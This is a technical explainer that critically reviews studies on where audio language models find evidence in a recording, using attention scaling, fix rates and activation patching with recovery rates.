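Kulkarni and colleagues next gave the models a short written caption, either instead of the recording or alongside it. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying which sound starts first was 60.4% with the recording, 71.6% with the caption and 67.2% with both. Kimi-Audio did best with both on all three tasks. They conclude that models underuse audio when text is available. But a caption may be better evidence for a language model, especially if it lists the sounds in order. Adding the recording to the caption also lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score, so the model can't have been ignoring the recording.

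### Changing the amount of attention or its spread

To test the two explanations, the researchers altered attention in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. Attention upweighting is meant to increase the total attention to the audio. For every audio token, it changes the score before the softmax:

new score = score + α × |score|

Attention scaling is meant to change how the attention is spread over the audio tokens:

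new score = α × score

An α above 1 sharpens the attention by enlarging the differences between audio tokens, and an α below 1 smooths it by shrinking them. The researchers applied these changes to the attention of the prompt's last token, of a keyword such as "earliest", or of both.

Upweighting and scaling are more similar than their names suggest. When a score is positive, upweighting with α = 0.5 and scaling with α = 1.5 both multiply it by 1.5. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Pay More Attention to Audio*, multiply the audio scores by 1.1 and present this as a way to increase attention to audio, although it is scaling by the definition above. Both methods change the amount of attention and its spread.

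We can see this with one text token that has a score of 0 and two audio tokens, one for the barking and one for the slam. The barking and slam tokens have scores of 1 and 2 in the first pair of columns, and −2 and −1 in the second pair.

| Change | Positive scores: audio's share of all attention | Positive scores: slam's share within audio | Negative scores: audio's share of all attention | Negative scores: slam's share within audio |
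|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 73% | 33% | 73% |
| Upweighting, α = 0.5 | 96% | 82% | 49% | 62% |
| Scaling, α = 2 | 98% | 88% | 13% | 88% |

Upweighting always raises the audio's share of attention, but it also sharpens attention when the scores are positive and smooths it when they are negative. Scaling the scores by 2 always sharpens attention and can either raise or lower the audio's share. Comparing the two methods therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of how much attention the audio gets from the effect of how widely attention is spread.

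A cleaner method is to add the same constant to every audio score, which changes the total attention on the audio but not the proportions within it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, tried this with image scores on a model that answers questions about where objects are in an image. Adding a constant didn't improve the model's accuracy, while scaling the scores improved it by up to 37.2 percentage points. This supports the idea that how attention is spread can matter more than how much there is, but the evidence covers only images. Kulkarni and colleagues took their scaling method from this work.

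DeSTA2.5-Audio's audio tokens don't stand for particular moments, so smoothing attention over them doesn't smooth it over time. For the same reason, we can't describe any effect of scaling in this model as moving attention to better moments.

### What the fix rates mean

Kulkarni and colleagues applied the changes to questions that a model had answered wrongly. The fix rate is the percentage of these answers that become right. They report fix rates of 20.5% for scaling and 15.8% for upweighting in Audio Flamingo 3, and 20.1% and 10.1% in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Averaging the task results in the paper gives slightly lower figures for upweighting:

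| Change at the keyword and last token, in all layers | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, α = 0.5 | 15.4% | 9.4% |
| Sharpening, α = 2 | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 13.1% | 20.1% |

The researchers infer that Audio Flamingo 3 attends to roughly the right places but not precisely enough, while DeSTA2.5-Audio attends to the wrong ones.

A fix rate of 20% is hard to interpret because it counts only wrong answers, which a change can correct but can't make worse. If a model replaced every wrong answer with a random choice among the other three options, it would fix 33% of them. Changing 60% of the wrong answers at random would fix 20%. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, so we can't tell how much better than random the changes were.

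The less helpful direction gives a rough idea of how many errors disturbing attention can fix by itself. For Audio Flamingo 3 this was smoothing, which fixed 13.1% of errors, and for DeSTA2.5-Audio it was sharpening, which fixed 9.7%. The opposite change fixed 7 and 10 percentage points more, respectively. Its advantage over upweighting also varies by task. On the longest-sound task, upweighting at both tokens fixed 19.8% of Audio Flamingo 3's errors, and sharpening fixed 18.7%.

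The researchers also measured accuracy on all questions, which counts right answers that become wrong:

| Task | Audio Flamingo 3, before → after | DeSTA2.5-Audio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Starts first | 59.84% → 51.13% | 50.75% → 51.70% |
| Ends last | 56.31% → 48.09% | 52.10% → 51.10% |
| Lasts longest | 58.41% → 47.77% | 57.14% → 52.22% |

Scaling in all layers lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, although the paper says it did so in all six. If the researchers used the same settings as for the best fix rates, scaling must have changed about three in ten of Audio Flamingo 3's right answers to wrong ones, and one in five of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. Replacing answers at random at those rates would have fixed only 10% and 7% of the errors, so the fix rates of about 20% look better than random. But models are usually less confident about their wrong answers, so a disturbance would change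 those more often than the right ones.

An intervention can also change which option letter a model prefers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with steering vectors made from questions in which each letter stood for a fixed judgement, such as C for "expected". The judgements were then given different letters. In one arrangement, steering still raised the margin of the original target letter by 3.00, while the margin of the target judgement fell by 0.33. Kulkarni and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the four letters, which keeps a preference for one letter from raising overall accuracy. Such a preference could still turn some wrong answers into right ones and so raise the fix rate. Asking each question again with the options in a different order would show whether a corrected answer stays correct.

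### Changing a single layer

Scaling in only one layer worked better. The researchers tried each layer separately and found that sharpening at layer 20 helped Audio Flamingo 3 most, while smoothing at layer 9 helped DeSTA2.5-Audio most. Average accuracy over both models rose from 55.9% to 59.1%, with Audio Flamingo 3 gaining 4.6 percentage points and DeSTA2.5-Audio gaining 1.8.

The paper describes no separate questions for choosing the layer, so the reported gains are probably too high. Audio Flamingo 3 has 28 layers and DeSTA2.5-Audio's language model has 32, and the best of that many results will look good partly by luck. Suppose changing a layer has no real benefit but alters whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, with improvements and errors equally likely. The standard deviation of the change in accuracy would be about 0.8 points, and the best of 32 independent layers would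 show a gain of about 1.6 points by chance.

DeSTA2.5-Audio's gain of 1.8 is hardly larger than that. The unaltered model's accuracy on the longest sound also differs by 2.2 points between two tables in the paper (54.92% and 57.14%). Audio Flamingo 3's gain is so large that this kind of luck is unlikely to explain it, though the true gain may be smaller. Chen and colleagues avoided part of the problem by choosing their scaling factor on separate validation questions.

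Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of layers matters. They multiplied the last token's audio scores by 1.1 in Qwen2.5-Omni and measured accuracy on MMAU:

| Layers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.9% |
| 10–20 | 73.6% |
| 20–28 | 71.4% |
| All | 1.4% |

An accuracy near 1% on multiple-choice questions is far below guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. This is surprising for such a small change, because doubling the scores in all layers lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by only about 9 points, and the two models share the same underlying language model. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues describe changing the last token of the sequence, which is a new token at each step of the answer, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues changed only tokens in the prompt.

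The MMAU results, including the gain of 2.5 points, have the same selection problem. But changing the middle layers also helped on another test, MMAR, where the same settings raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 56.6% to 61.2%. So a modest change to the audio scores in the right layers can improve answers, at least in models built on this language model.

For Audio Flamingo 3, the single-layer result is reasonable evidence that the answers depend on how layer 20 weights the audio tokens. It doesn't show which seconds matter, because scaling applies the same factor to every audio token and so strengthens the existing differences in attention between them. The researchers don't report whether sharpening moved attention onto the correct sound when it fixed an answer and away from it when it made an answer wrong, though they could check this using the recordings' labelled start and end times.

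## Copying hidden states from one run to another

In causal tracing, also called activation patching, researchers run a model on two different inputs and copy hidden states from one run into the other to find where the model holds information about a particular sound. If copying one token's hidden state into a run that gave the wrong answer makes the model answer correctly, that hidden state carries information the model can use to answer the question.

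### Three runs and a recovery rate

Take our 30-second clip and the question "What happened after the dog barked?". In the clean run, the model processes the original clip while the researcher saves its hidden states. Suppose it gives "door" a probability of 0.9. In the corrupted run, the question stays the same but the recording is silent, and the probability of "door" falls to 0.3. The patched run starts like the corrupted one. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the hidden states of one or more tokens with the saved ones and lets the model compute the remaining layers. If "door" now has a probability of 0.75, the recovery rate is:

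recovery rate = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.75

The copied states restored three quarters of what the model lost, a rate of 0.75. A rate of 0 means they restored nothing, and a negative rate means they made the right answer even less likely.

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee used this method on DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral. They asked the models to identify the kind of animal in a recording or a speaker's emotion, gender or language. Each prompt listed the options and ended with words such as "The speaker's gender is", so the next token was the answer. They used silence as the corrupted recording.

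The study included only examples that the model answered correctly with the original recording and incorrectly with silence. This can skew the sample. If a model always answers "male" when given silence, the filter excludes every male speaker, and the results describe only recordings of women.

### Where audio information reaches the prompt

Chen, Huang and Lee first copied the hidden states of all text tokens, one layer at a time. In the DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15 for most properties. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply between about layers 18 and 31. In Voxtral, recovery peaked earlier than in the other models for properties such as emotion and gender.

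The two ends of these curves are fixed. Before the first layer, the text tokens are the same in both runs, so copying them restores nothing. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so copying that token restores everything. In between, the curve shows how much of the necessary information has already reached the text tokens, because anything they would normally receive in later layers now comes from silent audio tokens.

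The Qwen result therefore means that this information reaches the text tokens late. Chen, Huang and Lee also suggest that developers could save computation by treating the early layers as text processors. Their experiment doesn't test this, because those layers may still be converting the audio tokens into a form that the text tokens can use.

They then copied the hidden states of one text token at a time. In all five models, recovery was highest at the last token, which they call a bottleneck. Copying at the words naming the possible answers also had an effect in the middle layers, for animals in the Qwen models and for languages in the DeSTA models and Voxtral. They suggest these words make the model search the audio for matching information.

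The last token would rank first in any such test, since copying its final hidden state always gives a recovery rate of 1. That state may contain little more than the finished answer. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models recordings with false written descriptions, such as a continuous alarm described as "not constant". They then repeated each question without the description. When the description had turned a right answer into a wrong one, copying the last token's hidden state from the run without the description into the run with it restored the right answer 81% of the time.

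They also copied this hidden state from other recordings chosen at random. On Qwen2-Audio's yes-or-no questions, copying from 107 of the 110 recordings with the same right answer restored the answer, while copying from the 90 with the opposite answer never did. An unrelated recording can't supply evidence about the alarm, so the copied state must mostly carry the answer "yes".

Patching text tokens can therefore show which prompt tokens and layers carry information from the audio, but not which second of the recording it came from. For example, the recovery rate at the last token could be 0.75 whether the evidence came from the barking at second 10 or the slam at second 20.

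### Restoring one stretch of audio at a time

To locate the evidence in time, a researcher can restore audio tokens instead. In our example, we could start from the silent run and copy in the slam's ten tokens, 500 to 509, before the first layer of the language model. If this raises "door" from 0.3 to 0.8, the recovery rate is 0.83. Repeating the test for each of the clip's 75 windows of ten tokens gives a curve over time. The curve is approximate because the encoder may have mixed information from other moments into each token.

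Repeating the test in all 32 layers of Qwen2-Audio would take 2,400 patched runs and show in which layers the slam's tokens still carry the information. A low rate in a late layer wouldn't mean that the slam was irrelevant, because the text tokens may normally receive the information in earlier layers, where the patched run had only silence at the slam's position.

Another option is to change a single event. The corrupted recording could contain a bell at second 20 instead of the slam, and the researcher could measure the margin of "door" over "bell". The result is easier to interpret because the rest of the recording stays the same. But the researcher has to know where the event is, so this design is better for following information through the network than for finding the evidence in an unlabelled recording.

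Primus and Widmer came close to this with pairs of 10-second recordings containing the same two sounds in opposite orders. They asked the model whether one sound came before or after the other and copied hidden states between the two runs. A score of 0 meant that copying left the model's output unchanged, and 1 meant that the output shifted fully to the one for the other recording.

In early layers, copying all the audio tokens had a strong effect and copying the text tokens had little. In middle layers, copying only the names of the sounds shifted the model's belief substantially. In late layers, copying the last token had the strongest effect of any single token. Copying the words "before or after" had little effect in any layer. These results trace information about the order of the sounds from the audio, through the sounds' names, to the answer.

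This fits their finding that altering the names' hidden states can shift before-and-after judgements. In real recordings, pushing a name's hidden states towards those of early or late sounds reversed 71% to 84% of the judgements that had originally gone the other way.

Primus and Widmer copied all the audio tokens together, so the swap doesn't show which seconds mattered. Copying one window at a time wouldn't work with their recordings. Suppose a dog barks at second 2 and a door slams at second 7, and the other recording has them the other way round. Copying only the tokens around second 2 would produce two slams and no bark, so the question would have no right answer. To avoid this, one could move one sound into a quiet stretch and copy the tokens for its old and new positions together.

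### Patching speech

Modica and Landin (2025), in *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, patched individual speech tokens. They studied Spirit LM, which turns speech into discrete tokens and processes them the same way as text. Their prompts were unfinished factual sentences, such as "Windows Media Player is developed by", in writing and in synthetic speech. To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the tokens of its subject, here "Windows Media Player". They then restored hidden states from the clean run.

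They first used forced alignment to find the subject's tokens in the spoken prompts. A speech recogniser estimates the probability of each letter in every short frame of audio, and an algorithm then finds the most probable way to match the known transcript to those frames. This gives each word a start and end time, and therefore a range of tokens.

Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 49 percentage points for written prompts but by only 1.9 points for the same prompts in speech. The probability for spoken prompts was already low without noise, since the model completed only 11% of the spoken facts correctly, compared with 74% of the written ones. On 70 spoken prompts that it did complete correctly, the drop was 16.9 points.

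Restoring the last token of the subject had a clear effect with written prompts. Modica and Landin found a much weaker effect at the same place in speech, and conclude that the model recalls facts in a similar way from speech and text. The evidence from speech is very weak. If their plots use natural logarithms, even the strongest effects for the 70 prompts are only about a tenth of a percentage point.

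One reason may be that they restored one token at a time. Spoken prompts averaged 63 tokens and written ones 10, so restoring a single token leaves most of a spoken subject noisy. They also list the noise, alignment errors and the limits of discrete speech tokens as possible causes.

Restoring several parts together can have a much larger effect than restoring them separately. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers at once in the text model GPT-2 XL had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. If neighbouring audio tokens behave similarly, the window of tokens restored together should cover a whole sound, and its score will describe the window rather than any one token in it.

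Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, studied Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox with pairs of sentences that differ in one fact, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and the same sentence with "Open". They generated both versions as speech and kept only pairs with the same number of audio tokens. Instead of patching every component separately, they estimated the effects from gradients:

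estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · average gradient

The researchers averaged the gradient over five steps between the two inputs, as in integrated gradients. In Qwen2-Audio, the components that mattered at the audio tokens barely overlapped with those that mattered at the tokens of a written version. The two sets overlapped much more at the question and answer tokens. The researchers grouped all audio positions together, so the results don't show when in the sentence the evidence occurred. Scoring each position separately could show whether the effect falls on "closed". But they generated each sentence as a new recording, so the timing and pronunciation of other words may differ too. Replacing only that word in an existing recording would give a cleaner test.

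Cho and colleagues then gave the models a spoken and a written version that contradicted each other. When they replaced the important text components' activations with averages, the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the speech rose from 0.33 to 0.82 on questions about adjectives. They conclude that the text pathway suppresses the audio. But the model had to choose between the spoken and the written answer, so weakening the text would favour the spoken one even if the model just added up the evidence from both.

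In another experiment, the researchers copied the audio tokens' hidden states from late layers into earlier ones. Averaged over eight languages, this raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. The late hidden states therefore contain useful information about the speech, but the researchers copied the states for the whole recording at once, so the experiment doesn't show which parts of it the models used.

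Copying hidden states between recordings also requires their tokens to line up. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of tone of voice, found that copying the hidden states at all positions could shift the output in the opposite direction from copying only the answer position. If the tokens line up, copying every hidden state after one layer should reproduce the other run's output. An opposite shift therefore suggests that the tokens did not line up or that the other run already favoured the unexpected answer.

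### Information can gather away from the evidence

A token may matter because it holds information the model has gathered from other moments. Shi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Matters*, found signs of this in video models by blocking attention. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL, received each video as four frames. They asked it about things like the order of events and the direction of movement. In five neighbouring layers, they let the question's tokens attend to only one of the frames.

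On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right answer fell by more than 8 percentage points when only the first frame was available, but typically by less than 2 when only the last frame was. Blocking attention between frames did the most damage around layer 10, and blocking the question's attention to the frames did the most around layer 15. The model apparently combines information from the frames first, gathers it in the last frame, and then passes it to the question.

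To check whether the last frame simply showed the most useful scene, the researchers reversed videos for yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on order. The pattern also reversed. The last frame now caused the largest drop in probability, and the first frame raised it. This would make sense if they kept scoring the original answer, because the last frame would now contain information about the reversed order and support the opposite answer.

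In our clip, the tokens for the final half-second could similarly come to hold the order of the barking and the slam. Patching a middle layer would then point to second 30, although nothing happens there. Audio models may not do this as much, since blocking attention between chunks of audio hardly changed the answers in Suharitdamrong and colleagues' experiments. Even in video, the last frame doesn't hold everything, since limiting the question to that frame in layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.8% to 67.9%.

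A researcher can avoid the problem by patching audio tokens before the first layer, when the language model hasn't yet combined them, or by changing the sound itself.

### Is silence a neutral comparison?

The choice of corrupted input can change which parts of a model seem important. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a text prompt's key words with replacing those words, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The peak effect of restoring the middle layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

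They found a possible reason in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Heads that copy the right name, here "Mary", normally give it 0.58 of their attention. After noise, these heads gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. After replacement, the heads worked normally, but with the names exchanged. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half after noise. Restoring an important part of the network can therefore give a low recovery rate because the corruption disrupted the rest.

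Silence isn't necessarily a neutral input, as Li, Lin and Lee's experiment with silence and maths questions showed. Chen, Huang and Lee describe it as neutral, with no information about the property in question, but when a question is about a speaker, silence contradicts the assumption that someone is speaking. Silence does keep the number of audio tokens the same, and it is a real recording rather than noise added to hidden states.

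Using silence as the corrupted recording can distort the recovery rate. Suppose the model gives "female" a probability of 0.9 with the original recording. With silence, it gives "female" and "male" 0.1 each and spreads the rest over words such as "unknown". If we then restore a hidden state that contains only the information that someone is speaking, both options might rise to 0.45. The recovery rate for "female" would be 0.44, although the hidden state contains nothing about gender. Measuring the logit margin between "female" and "male" would avoid this problem, because the margin would still be zero. Replacing the silence with a male voice saying the same words as in the original recording would also avoid it. Repeating the experiment with such recordings would show whether the differences between DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral depend on the use of silence.

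Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability for another reason. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, so parts of the model that reduce the right answer's probability are easy to miss. The two measures can also give different recovery rates. If "door" has only one competitor, the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.75 correspond to logit differences of 2.20, −0.85 and 1.10. The recovery rate is 0.75 using probability and 0.64 using the logit difference.

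A comparison can also make an effect impossible to find. Gao and colleagues also copied the hidden states of audio tokens, from one token in the middle of the recording up to all of them, and restored no answers. They take this as a sign that the errors don't come from perception. But both runs used the same recording, placed before the text, so the audio tokens' hidden states were identical and copying them couldn't change anything. Copying the hidden states of the question's tokens restored no answers either. That result is more informative, because these tokens came after the false description and their hidden states could differ.

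### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying clean hidden states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the states they replace are necessary. As with masking, the two tests can disagree. If either of two text tokens is enough for the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. If both tokens are needed, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one removes the answer.

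Gao and colleagues ran both tests on the last token. The layer at which they could restore the answer and the layer at which they could break it differed by 1.4 on average and by 5.9 at most. Close agreement is likely for the last token because all the information has to reach it by the end, but less likely for audio tokens, which can hold the same information in several places.

Cho and colleagues found that 10% of Ultravox's components were enough to recover more than 80% of its original performance when they replaced the activations of all the others. Yet when they removed both the text and the audio components they had identified, the model still favoured the written answer in 56% to 65% of cases. The remaining components could therefore produce much of the preference for text.

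Ma and colleagues cancelled a layer's changes to the audio tokens inside the interval a model had stated, which tests only whether those changes are necessary. A small effect would be hard to interpret for a long sound such as our 5-second barking, because any half-second of it might be enough for the model to recognize a dog.
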